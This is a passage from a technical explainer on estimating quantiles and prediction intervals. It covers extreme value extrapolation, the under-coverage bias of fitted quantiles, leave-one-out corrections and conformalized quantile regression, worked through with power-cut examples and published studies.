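When the assumption is right, it makes better use of the data. Suppose that n outcomes come from one Gaussian distribution. The sample mean has variance σ²/n, the sample standard deviation has a variance of about σ²/(2n) for large n, and their errors are independent. The Gaussian estimate of a quantile, mean plus z standard deviations, therefore has variance

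(σ²/n) × (1 + z²/2)

which is 2.35σ²/n for the 0.95-quantile.

The direct estimate is the level that has 95 percent of the sample at or below it. Let q be the true τ-quantile and f(q) the probability density there. The share of the sample at or below q varies around τ with variance τ(1 − τ)/n. Raising the level by a small distance d adds about f(q) × d to that share, so an error in the share turns into an error in the quantile after division by f(q). The variance of the direct estimate is

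τ(1 − τ) / (n f(q)²)

For a Gaussian outcome, the density at the 0.95-quantile is 0.103/σ, so the direct estimate has a variance of 4.47σ²/n. This is 1.9 times the variance of the Gaussian estimate, so the direct method needs about 1,900 cases to match the precision of the Gaussian formula with 1,000. The ratio rises to 3.8 at the 0.99-quantile and 15 at the 0.999-quantile.

The Gaussian formula can be the better choice when data are very scarce, even if the data aren't Gaussian. For the exponential power cuts, it puts the 0.95-quantile 0.35 hours too low, however large the sample, but its estimates vary less from sample to sample than the direct ones. By the same kind of large-sample calculation, the Gaussian formula has the smaller mean squared error below about 75 power cuts, and the direct estimate does above that. A designer with 50 cases therefore has a reason to use the Gaussian formula,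 although its low bias could dangerously undersize the battery.

### Why the far tail is hard

The direct estimate's standard error is the square root of its variance:

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

In the far tail, f(q) is close to zero, so the standard error is large. With 1,000 exponential power cuts, it is 0.14 hours at the 0.95-quantile, 0.31 hours at the 0.99-quantile and 1.00 hour at the 0.999-quantile. Only one cut in the sample is likely to exceed the 0.999-quantile. The 0.9999-quantile probably lies beyond every observation, where the formula is no longer useful.

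The pinball loss has the same weakness. The derivative of its expected value with respect to the prediction q is F(q) − τ, so its curvature at the minimum is the outcome density f(q). Nava and Sigrist use this fact to measure the uncertainty of fitted quantiles. Where outcomes are sparse, the curve is nearly flat, and many different predictions have almost the same expected loss. Conditional quantiles are even harder to estimate, because only outcomes at similar inputs are informative about them.

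Extreme value theory estimates far quantiles by extrapolating from less extreme ones. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review how researchers combine it with machine learning. The usual method starts from a high but well-observed quantile u, at a level τ₀ such as 0.95. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which outcomes exceed u. This family of curves has a scale s and a shape γ. A positive γ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative γ means that outcomes have a finite maximum. The estimate of a more extreme quantile is

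Q(τ) ≈ u + (s/γ) × {[(1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)]^γ − 1}

or, when γ is zero, u + s × ln[(1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)].

For the power cuts, the 0.95-quantile is 3.00 hours, s is 1 hour and γ is zero. The formula then gives 3.00 + ln 50 = 6.91 hours for the 0.999-quantile, which is exactly right. Other values of γ lead to very different answers:

| Shape γ | 0.999-quantile | 0.9999-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (maximum of 8 h) | 5.71 h | 6.56 h |
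| 0 | 6.91 h | 9.21 h |
| 0.2 | 8.93 h | 15.33 h |

A sample of 1,000 power cuts has only about 50 above the 0.95-quantile. With so few, the standard error of γ is about 0.14, so the data could not reliably rule out either of the other two shapes. The extrapolated 0.999-quantile would have a standard error of about 0.8 hours, only slightly smaller than the direct estimate's 1.0 hours. At the 0.9999-quantile, the standard error of the extrapolated estimate would be about 2 hours, but the direct method gives no usable estimate there.

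This approach does not assume a Gaussian distribution, but it does make an assumption about the tail. The distribution of excesses over a threshold must approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, and the chosen threshold must be high enough for the approximation to hold. Engelke and colleagues note that most well-known distributions meet the first condition. No data can confirm the second beyond the largest observation. For example, if blown fuses cause short power cuts and fallen lines cause day-long ones, a record that contains only blown fuses cannot be used to estimate the tail of long cuts.

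When the model has inputs, an ordinary quantile regression first predicts the threshold for each input, and a second model, fitted to the cases above the threshold, then predicts s and γ. Researchers have built the second model with random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. A forest that learns s and γ can predict values beyond its training data, unlike the quantile forests described earlier.

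### Conformal intervals at extreme levels

Conformal prediction cannot give a finite interval when α is smaller than about one divided by the number of calibration cases. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) extends it to smaller α. The one-sided version starts from a predicted high quantile and records how far each calibration outcome lies above or below it. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 5 percent of these errors, extrapolates to the required level, and adds the result to the predicted quantile.

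The best single estimate of the extreme error was often too low in their simulations with small calibration sets. They therefore use the upper end, U, of a confidence interval for the error's (1 − α₁)-quantile. If U is at least as large as that quantile with probability 1 − α₂, a new error stays at or below U with probability at least

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

A bound on the error reaches 1 − α coverage if the confidence limit has an α/2 chance of falling below the true quantile and a new error has an α/2 chance of exceeding that quantile. A 99.9 percent bound can therefore use a 99.95 percent upper confidence limit for the 0.9995-quantile of the errors.

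Pasche and colleagues simulated heavy-tailed outcomes with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and stated miss rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Their preferred version reached the stated coverage on average in every scenario when it started from the true quantiles, but fell slightly short in one of 15 scenarios when it started from a neural network's predictions. It also reached the stated coverage with a badly fitting linear model. The intervals were often wider than necessary, especially when the errors were Gaussian. In the hardest case, with 1,000 calibration cases and a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, the calculation failed in up to 85 percent of runs. Pasche and colleagues recommend a substitute based on resampling when this happens.

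They tested the method on real data by forecasting the flow of the river Aare one day ahead in Bern, where floods have been among the costliest in Switzerland. They fitted the models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated on the next 10 years and tested on the following 38. The calibration gave more weight to days from the same season. At the 99.99 percent level, ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, while the new intervals were finite and met the target coverage for every prediction model.

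That result is weak evidence for the 99.99 percent level. At the stated rate, only 1.4 days in 38 years should exceed the bound, so the bound meets the target only if at most one day exceeds it. If the days are independent, a bound that fails twice as often as stated has a 23 percent chance of passing this test. Pasche and colleagues also left out the years after 1999 because of a major distribution shift. Their method has no finite-sample guarantee, and they note that none is possible this far beyond the data without further assumptions.

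Extreme value methods have also failed where data were scarce and dependent over time. In *Reaching the Tail*, Aadithiyan (2026) found that six-month coverage for recession forecasts was only 67.8 percent. An extreme value correction did not close the gap, but choosing a more varied calibration set raised coverage to 81.4 percent.

### Noise in the outcome and ignorance in the model

An interval can be too narrow because outcomes vary more than the model predicts, or because the model was trained on too few similar cases. Henning describes these as aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that remains because the inputs do not determine the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, ignorance about the relation between inputs and outcomes. More data of the same kind reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

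The boundary depends on what people measure. In Henning's example, a coin toss is pure noise to someone who doesn't measure the throw. With that measurement, they could predict the result, but they would first have to learn the physics. Similarly, recording a power line's age may explain some of the variation in power cuts, but it gives the model one more relation to learn.

Quantile regression estimates the noise in the data. Its training loss depends only on predictions at the training inputs, so at an input unlike any of these, the fitted quantiles can take almost any value, and the interval between them may be narrow even where training data are scarce. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) illustrates how quantile regression differs from other methods on simulated data with skewed noise. Quantile regression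 captured the skew, while ensembles and some Bayesian methods mainly showed greater uncertainty where training data were scarce.

An ensemble is a set of models trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful the models tend to agree, and elsewhere they often diverge. For an ensemble of Gaussian networks, the two kinds of uncertainty add up as variances:

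total variance = average of the σ² values + variance of the μ values

Suppose five networks all predict a standard deviation of 1 hour for a remote site, but predict means of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 4 hours. The variance from noise is 1 and the variance from disagreement between the networks is 1.7, so the combined standard deviation is 1.64 hours. More records from that site should reduce the variance from disagreement.

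A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over its parameter values, updates it with the data, and averages its predictions over the updated distribution. In the simplest case, with n outcomes of known variance σ² and no prior information about their mean, the predictive variance for the next outcome is σ² + σ²/n. Uncertainty about the mean widens the prediction interval by 12 percent when n is 4 and by about 0.1 percent when n is 400.

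Nava and Sigrist estimate quantiles with Bayesian methods, using a likelihood proportional to exp(−ρ_τ/λ), where ρ_τ is the pinball loss and λ is a scale. Parameter values with lower loss have higher likelihood, and the result is a probability distribution for the quantile. In their model of school test scores, the quantile is known more precisely for a school with many pupils than for a school with few. However, a range of plausible values for the 0.95-quantile is not a prediction interval, and a user still has to decide how far to raise the bound to account for this uncertainty.

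Disagreement between models is only a rough measure of ignorance, because models with the same data and design can make the same mistake. Schrödter and colleagues also tested an earlier tree-height map made with an ensemble of Gaussian networks. Its 90 percent intervals averaged 12.8 metres wide but covered only 64 percent of the measurements. The earlier map's height predictions were also much less accurate, so this result does not isolate the effect of the ensemble, but it does show that an ensemble with wide intervals can still have poor coverage.

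The digital twins review warns that adding separate bounds for noise and ignorance does not generally produce calibrated predictions. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) instead weights the quantile-based and ensemble-based parts separately and calibrates both. However, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that conformal intervals do not control what happens outside the range of the calibration data.

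### A direct comparison on particle collisions

*Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) compares learned Gaussian and quantile intervals on a problem with known answers. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider need scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each result of a particle collision is. An exact calculation can take minutes or hours, while a neural network trained to approximate it takes microseconds. The amplitude has no random noise, so the intervals describe the network's own errors.

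The two networks were the same size and trained on the same data, about 200,000 collisions. One predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and the other predicted 49 quantiles. When Dubey and colleagues added Gaussian noise of 1 to 5 percent to the training amplitudes, both networks had almost perfect marginal coverage. Without the added noise, their coverage differed. The table shows the coverage of 68 percent intervals for collisions that produce a Z boson and either one or two gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Most of the data were at low mass, where the particles produced have a low combined mass.

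| Collision | Mass region | Gaussian network | Quantile network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gluon | Low | up to 100% | close to 68% |
| One gluon | High | below 50% in places | near zero in places |
| Two gluons | Low | above 68% | close to 68% |
| Two gluons | High | mostly 50–60% | below 20% |

At low masses, the Gaussian intervals were too wide because the errors were not Gaussian, while the quantile network adapted to their shape. At high masses, training data were scarce, and both networks gave intervals that were too narrow. With two gluons, the quantile network did much worse there than the Gaussian network. Dubey and colleagues attribute this difference to the central limit theorem, since errors in more complex collisions combine more separate contributions. The efficiency calculation suggests that the quantile network also had too little high-mass data, because it has to learn the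 shape of the errors as well as their size.

With one gluon, the quantile network's 68 percent intervals had nearly correct marginal coverage because high-mass collisions were too rare to affect the average. Correcting each mass region separately would require enough calibration cases in every region. Dubey and colleagues note that sampling more cases from the sparse regions can help to some extent. Physicists can calculate such cases on demand, but a hospital or a carmaker usually has to wait for them to occur.

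## Why fitted quantiles miss their stated coverage

Fitted quantile bounds tend to cover too few outcomes even when the model has the right form and new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. This is because a model trained on limited data also fits some of the noise. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) derives how much coverage a linear model loses this way.

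Their setting is a favourable one for quantile regression. The outcome is a linear function of d inputs plus noise, the inputs are Gaussian, and the noise does not depend on them. Every conditional quantile is then a linear function too, so a linear model can represent it exactly. The noise can have almost any smooth distribution. For a level τ above 0.5 and a small ratio d/n, where n is the number of training cases, the fitted τ-quantile covers about

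τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n

of new outcomes. The theorem describes the limit in which n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. Classical theory keeps d fixed while n grows, and in that limit the shortfall disappears.

With d = 100 inputs and n = 1,000 cases, d/n is 0.1, and a fitted 0.9-quantile covers about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86 of new outcomes, so about 14 percent exceed it instead of 10. By the same formula, keeping the miss rate of a 0.95-quantile at or below 5.5 percent takes at least 90 cases per input.

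Low quantiles have the mirror-image problem, so an interval loses coverage at both ends. If it runs from the α/2-quantile to the (1 − α/2)-quantile, each end loses (1 − α)/2 × d/n. As long as the ends do not cross, the interval covers about

(1 − α) × (1 − d/n)

A 90 percent interval fitted with ten cases per input covers only about 81 percent of outcomes, so it misses nearly twice as often as stated.

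### Why the errors do not cancel

Suppose that power cuts at every site have the exponentially distributed durations of the battery example, with a 0.95-quantile of 3 hours. Because of estimation errors, a model predicts 2 hours for half of the sites and 4 hours for the other half. The average prediction is right, but batteries sized to these predictions run out in 13.5 percent of cuts at the first group of sites and 1.8 percent at the second. The average across both groups is 7.7 percent instead of 5 percent.

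The distribution function F is concave in the upper tail, meaning it flattens as it rises, so lowering a bound there reduces coverage more than raising it by the same amount increases it. Errors in the slopes of a linear model make the bound too low for some inputs and too high for others, so they reduce coverage on average.

The size of the loss follows from the variance of a directly estimated quantile, τ(1 − τ)/(n f²), where f is the outcome density at the quantile. If the inputs have a variance of 1, each slope has about this variance as well, and d slopes together give the bound a mean squared error d times as large. Writing f′ for the slope of the density, which is negative in the upper tail, the change in coverage is approximately

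f × (error in the intercept) + ½ f′ × τ(1 − τ)/f² × d/n

The intercept has its own systematic error, which can lower or raise coverage depending on the noise. For Gaussian noise at τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, errors in the slopes lower coverage by 3.3 percentage points and the error in the intercept lowers it by another 0.7. If the noise has an exponential upper tail, the slope errors lower coverage by 4.5 points and the intercept error raises it by 0.5. Coverage falls by 4 points in both cases because the terms that depend on the shape of the noise cancel.

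Quantiles fitted without the pinball loss can also fall short of their stated coverage. Bai and colleagues proved that, for levels above 0.75, small errors in the slopes always reduce coverage, whatever the estimation method. The reduction is at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the error. The proof allows the spread of outcomes to vary with the inputs, but it assumes a known intercept, symmetrically distributed inputs, and symmetric noise with a single peak.

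### Coverage on real data

In simulations with 100 inputs, coverage closely matched the full theory. The simple formula was accurate for almost all ratios up to 0.5 at the 0.8 level, but only for small ratios at the 0.9 and 0.95 levels.

Bai and colleagues then fitted 0.9-quantiles to six real datasets, training on 80 percent of each and testing on the rest. They compared a linear model with networks that had two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units. In one version of the wider network, they left the hidden layers at their random starting values and trained only the last layer. The table shows the percentage of test outcomes at or below the predicted quantile, averaged over eight runs.

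| Dataset | Inputs | Training cases | Linear | 64 units | 512 units | 512 units, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Bicycle hire | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Pupils' achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Medical spending, survey 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
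| Medical spending, survey 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
| Medical spending, survey 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The linear models came close to 90 percent, while the fully trained networks fell short on every dataset. The wide network did worst on the crime data, where it had about 315,000 parameters and only 1,599 training cases. When Bai and colleagues trained it for the 0.95-quantile instead, 26 percent of test outcomes exceeded its predictions, about five times the stated 5 percent.

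The number of parameters alone does not reliably predict the shortfall. The network with fixed hidden layers still had 513 trainable parameters on the crime data. With 513 in place of d, the formula gives coverage of about 77 percent, but the network reached 87.9 percent. Training in small steps may have stopped well before the network fitted the noise as closely as it could.

The formula also overstated the loss for linear models on real inputs. Bai and colleagues reduced the number of training cases from survey 20 while keeping all 139 inputs. They repeated the test with artificial outcomes from a linear model with Gaussian noise, to rule out a wrong model form as the cause.

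| d/n | Formula | Real outcomes | Artificial outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.6% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 82.0% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 84.8% | 83.7% |

Bai and colleagues read the similar results for real and artificial outcomes as evidence that their theory may hold broadly. The error was in the direction the theory predicts, but at ratios of 0.1 and above the loss of coverage was only about a quarter to a third of what the formula gives. Possible reasons are incomplete training and overlap between survey questions, which would mean the 139 inputs carry fewer than 139 separate pieces of information. The formula is therefore more useful for warning that coverage may fall short than for correcting the shortfall in a particular dataset.

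The problem is most extreme when there are far more input variables than training cases. In the same kind of linear model with symmetric noise, gradient descent then converges to a fit that passes through every training outcome, whatever the target quantile level. Its coverage on new cases is close to 50 percent.

### Aiming for a higher level

An obvious remedy is to fit a higher quantile than the one required. If t is the level used in fitting, the formula gives a coverage of t − (t − 1/2) × d/n. Setting this equal to τ and solving for t gives

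t = (τ − d/2n) / (1 − d/n)

For τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, t is 0.85/0.9, or about 0.944. Fitting the 0.944-quantile should cover 90 percent of new outcomes. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) prints this adjustment with 1 − d/2n in the denominator. This must be a slip, because that denominator would give 0.895 and make the undercoverage worse.

The adjustment reaches its limit when d/n = 2(1 − τ), which is 0.2 for a 0.9-quantile, because t is then 1 and cannot go higher. Gibbs and colleagues simulated a harder case, with 90 inputs and 300 training examples. Outcomes exceeded the fitted 0.9-quantile more than 20 percent of the time, rather than the intended 10 percent. The undercoverage was already visible with 15 inputs.

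Gibbs and colleagues estimate the shortfall from the training data rather than from a formula. Leave-one-out validation omits one case, refits the model, and checks whether the new bound covers the omitted outcome. Repeating this for every case estimates the coverage of new outcomes without permanently setting data aside. With n training cases, doing this directly takes n fits for each setting considered.

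### All leave-one-out results from one fit

Linear quantile regression is a linear programme, and every linear programme has a companion problem called its dual. Here the dual assigns a number ηᵢ to each training case:

maximise Σ ηᵢyᵢ subject to Σ ηᵢ = 0, Σ ηᵢxᵢ = 0 and −(1 − τ) ≤ ηᵢ ≤ τ

The number ηᵢ is the rate at which the minimum total loss changes as the outcome yᵢ rises. It equals τ if the outcome lies above the fitted line and −(1 − τ) if it lies below. If the line passes through the outcome, ηᵢ can take any value from −(1 − τ) to τ. Many solvers return these numbers with the coefficients.

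Gibbs and colleagues proved that, apart from ties, the leave-one-out fit covers case i exactly when ηᵢ is negative. With all other cases fixed, the smallest total loss is a convex function of yᵢ. It is lowest when yᵢ equals the prediction of the model fitted without case i, because case i then adds no loss. Below that prediction, the loss falls as yᵢ rises, so ηᵢ is negative, while above it the loss rises and ηᵢ is positive.

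The outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 give a small example. With no inputs and τ = 0.7, the fitted quantile is 4.

| Omitted outcome | η from the full fit | Quantile fitted without it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | −0.3 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | −0.3 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 | no |
| 20 | 0.7 | 3 | no |

The full fit covers four of the five outcomes it was trained on, but leave-one-out coverage is only three in five. The signs in the second column give the leave-one-out figure without refitting. At τ = 0.75, η for the outcome 4 would be zero, and the quantile fitted without that outcome could lie anywhere from 3 to 20. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the inputs or a tiny penalty on the coefficients breaks such ties. Gibbs and colleagues found that they could usually ignore these ties on real data.

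Counting these values also recovers the formula of Bai and colleagues. With 100 inputs and 1,000 cases, a fitted 0.9-quantile passes through about 100 training outcomes. When d/n is small, their η values are spread roughly evenly from −0.1 to 0.9, averaging 0.4. Across all 1,000 cases the η values must sum to zero, so about 850 outcomes lie below the line and 50 above it. About 10 of the 100 on the line have negative values, and adding these to the 850 below gives leave-one-out coverage of 860 in 1,000, or 86 percent. The bound appears to cover 95 percent of its training data.

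### Corrections without held-out data

Because these estimates take little compute, a program can search for the fitting level that brings leave-one-out coverage closest to τ. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, this restored 90 percent coverage for ratios d/n up to 0.1. At larger ratios, even fitting at a level just below 1 gave too little coverage.

They therefore add a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared slopes, which keeps the slopes small and reduces overfitting. For each value of λ, the program finds the level that gives the right leave-one-out coverage. It then chooses the λ for which misses are least related to any single input. Keeping the level at τ and raising only the penalty can also restore coverage, but it tends to shrink the slopes too much. Tuning both the level and the penalty gave more accurate slopes at every ratio they simulated.

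Another correction fixes the intercept at a constant c, refits the slopes around it, and searches for the c that gives the right leave-one-out coverage. Conformalized quantile regression also adds a constant, but calculates it from held-out data. The refitting method also needs a ridge penalty. Without one, at ratios of 0.3 and above, the search almost always ended at the largest constant allowed, and coverage was still too low. Allowing larger constants did not help, because the slopes can grow with the constant and offset it.

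Full conformal inference includes the new case in the fit. For a guessed outcome y, it adds the new inputs and y to the training data and refits the model. The bound is the largest y that the refitted quantile covers. The new case influences the fit in the same way as the training cases, which removes the training data's advantage. For independent draws from any one distribution, coverage is at least τ. It can be well above τ because the method counts every outcome on the fitted line as covered. In the example with 1,000 cases, it would cover about 95 percent instead of 90.

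An earlier method by Gibbs and colleagues removes this excess with a random number. It computes η for the new case at each guessed y, draws a threshold uniformly between −(1 − τ) and τ, and sets the bound at the largest y whose η does not exceed the threshold. Coverage is then exactly τ on average over the draws, but the bound for a given case depends on the draw. In a simulation with 40 inputs and 200 cases, the average bound varied by a factor of almost 2.5 with the draw, and the miss rate ranged from half to twice the target. An engineer would struggle to defend a safety limit that changes this much between runs on the same data.

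The new version replaces the random threshold with the τ-quantile of the η values from the training data. In the example with 1,000 cases, 850 values are −0.1 and the next 100 range from −0.1 to 0.9, so the threshold would be about 0.4. The same data now always give the same bound. The method is still slow because each new case requires computation that typically grows with the cube of the number of inputs. With the other two corrections, a new prediction is a single weighted sum.

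### How the corrections compare

Gibbs and colleagues tested the methods on crime rates, with up to 99 inputs and 400 training cases, and on how often readers shared news articles, with up to 55 inputs and 200 training cases. They built 90 percent intervals and repeated each test on 20 random splits of the data. The coverage of ordinary quantile regression fell as they added inputs. All the corrected methods reached the 90 percent target, including conformalized quantile regression with a quarter of the training data held out.

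Adjusting the level or the constant gave the narrowest intervals, while the randomized conformal method gave the widest, with a median width up to twice that of the level adjustment. The fixed threshold also gave wider intervals than either adjustment, but its misses were less concentrated at particular input values.

The narrower intervals have weaker theoretical support. The randomized method's coverage holds for any sample size and any data distribution, as long as the cases are independent draws from it. For the new methods, Gibbs and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out estimate and the fixed threshold converge to the correct values as n and d grow together, in a linear model with Gaussian inputs and d/n below about 0.64. In a small sample, the leave-one-out estimate is noisy. If its 200 yes-or-no results were independent, an estimate of 90 percent would have a standard error of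 about 2 percentage points.

The shortcut through η also requires the training loss to be a convex function of the coefficients. The loss is convex for linear models, with or without a ridge penalty, and for a network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed, but not for a network whose layers are all trained. Networks of this last kind lost the most coverage in the tests by Bai and colleagues. They need a correction that works without access to the fitting problem, which held-out data make possible.

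## Correcting quantile intervals with held-out data

Split conformal prediction treats the fitted model as a black box and measures its errors on data that played no part in the fitting. It divides the labelled cases at random into a training set and a calibration set. In the simplest version, an ordinary regression model learns a prediction μ(x) from the training set, and each of the n calibration cases supplies an absolute error |y − μ(x)|. For coverage of 1 − α, the method sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

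k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If this error is Q, the interval for a new case runs from μ(x) − Q to μ(x) + Q.

Q is a single number, so the interval is 2Q wide for every input. Suppose half of all power cuts happen in the town and half at the rural site, and the model correctly predicts their mean lengths of 0.5 and 1.5 hours. With plenty of calibration data, Q for a 90 percent interval is 1.44 hours, so every interval is 2.88 hours wide. These intervals cover 98 percent of power cuts in the town but only 82 percent at the rural site. A third of the town's interval is below zero.

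### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, apply the same ranking to a fitted quantile interval, so that the width can follow the spread of the outcomes. The method, known as CQR, fits a lower and an upper quantile on the training set, usually at the levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. Any of the estimators described earlier will do. Each calibration case then receives the score

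s = max(lower − y, y − upper)

An outcome outside the interval has a positive score, equal to its distance from the nearer end. An outcome inside has a negative score of the same size as its distance from the nearer end. For a fitted interval from 0.5 to 3.0 hours, three power cuts would score as follows:

| Outcome | lower − y | y − upper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 h | −2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 h | 0.2 | −2.7 | 0.2 |
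| 2.6 h | −2.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Q is now the score at rank k, and the corrected interval runs from lower − Q to upper + Q.

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so Q is the 18th smallest score. Suppose the sorted scores end in −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5 hours. The four positive scores mean that the fitted intervals missed four of the 19 outcomes. Q is 0.4, so an interval from 0.5 to 3.0 hours becomes one from 0.1 to 3.4 hours. The correction would be the same if the largest score were 150 instead of 1.5.

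When the fitted intervals are too wide, Q is negative and the correction narrows them. If the sorted scores end in −0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, then Q is −0.3 and the same interval shrinks to 0.8 to 2.7 hours. A fitted interval less than 0.6 hours wide would become empty, because its lower end would move above its upper end, and every outcome at that input would count as a miss.

Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026), in *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, give a practical example of the correction narrowing intervals. They predicted six rates at which water changes form in simulated clouds. For riming, in which liquid drops freeze onto ice particles, the 90 percent intervals of a quantile forest covered 97.7 percent of outcomes before the correction and 88.6 percent after.

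Some applied work prevents narrowing by replacing every negative score with zero. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) does this for predictions of stress in soft biological tissue. In the example with Q = −0.3, this would give Q = 0 and leave the interval at 0.5 to 3.0 hours. The coverage guarantee still holds, but intervals that were too wide before the correction stay that way.

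The cut-off can also be a deliberate precaution. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses it when correcting a learned estimate of how safe a controlled system will remain. The score is the amount by which the model overestimates safety, or zero if the model underestimates it, so the correction can lower the estimate but never raise it.

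### Why the ranks guarantee coverage

A new outcome lies inside the corrected interval exactly when its score is at most Q, because both lower − y and y − upper must then be at most Q. Suppose the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Their n + 1 scores are then exchangeable too, because the quantile model was trained on other data. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

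The new score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. The coverage is therefore

P(new outcome inside) = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, so

1 − α ≤ P(new outcome inside) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90 percent. With 20 cases, the rank k is 19 and coverage is 19/21, or 90.5 percent. Adding 1 to n accounts for the new case. Without it, the rank for 19 cases would still be 18, because 19 × 0.9 = 17.1 rounds up to 18. But the rank for 10 cases would be 9 instead of 10, and coverage would be only 9/11, or 82 percent.

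Tied scores can raise coverage above the upper bound but cannot lower it, so the lower bound still holds. Romano and colleagues saw this on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where many scores were tied and the intervals from the corrected forests covered too many outcomes.

The proof doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but it does require that the calibration data not influence the model. An engineer can tune a network freely by cross-validation within the training set. But if the engineer corrects ten networks and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals on the calibration set, that choice depends on the calibration scores, and the proof no longer applies.

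Widening an interval after the correction cannot lower its coverage, because the wider interval contains the original one. *PRecover 1.0* rounds the ends of its corrected intervals outwards to powers of ten and describes this as giving up the formal guarantee, but this rounding only widens the intervals. The shortfall in observed coverage, which was 88.1 and 87.0 percent against a target of 90, must have another cause, such as a difference between the calibration and test data.

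### How many calibration cases are enough

The rank k must not exceed n, or there is no score to use and the interval has to be infinite. The condition (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n can be rearranged to

n ≥ (1 − α)/α

A 90 percent interval needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 95 percent interval 19, a 99 percent interval 99 and a 99.9 percent interval 999. At these minimum sizes Q is the largest score, so one unusual calibration case determines the width of every interval.

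Even above the minimum, a particular calibration set can be unlucky. The guaranteed 90 percent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases, whereas a deployed system normally uses one set. For independent cases with continuous scores, the coverage that one set achieves has a known distribution. Let G(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. The values of G at the n calibration scores are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage is G(Q), which is the k-th smallest of these n uniform values, and that follows a Beta distribution:

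coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its variance is k(n + 1 − k) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)]. Tabbara and colleagues give the same distribution but print its mean with n + 2 in the denominator. With 19 cases, their formula would give a mean of 86 percent, which contradicts the guarantee.

The table applies the formula to a nominal level of 90 percent.

| Calibration cases | Rank used | Mean coverage | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of coverage below 85% |
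|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 | 23% |
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 | below 0.01% |

A designer who wants confidence in one particular calibration set can use a higher rank. With 100 cases, taking the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gives a 97.6 percent chance that the true coverage is at least 90 percent. The intervals are then wider and cover 95 percent of outcomes on average. This confidence also requires more calibration cases. To be 95 percent confident that coverage reaches the nominal level, a 90 percent interval needs at least 29 cases instead of 9, and a 99.9 percent interval needs at least 2,995 instead of 999.

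These figures apply to independent cases, and related measurements carry less information. Simm and colleagues had 1.6 million calibration cases, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 percentage points. Yet one of their corrected forests covered only 86.4 percent of outcomes, which they suggest could be due to sampling variability or a mild violation of exchangeability. Chance alone is a plausible explanation only if the cases were strongly related. They may have been, because the calibration cases came from six simulated days in 2022 and the test cases from seven in 2023.

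Bahmani handles related measurements by treating each test as one case. In a test, a laboratory stretches a tissue sample step by step and records the stress at each step, so the measurements are closely related. Bahmani takes the largest score in each test and ranks these maxima across tests. If the tests are exchangeable, the corrected interval contains a new sample's whole stress curve with the stated probability. One example has eight calibration tests, which can support a guarantee of at most 8/9, or 89 percent, however many measurements each test contains.

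Cases held out for calibration cannot be used for training. Romano and colleagues use half of the available data for calibration, while other studies use a quarter. The leave-one-out corrections for linear models avoid this loss of training data, but they do not extend to fully trained networks.

### Results on benchmark data

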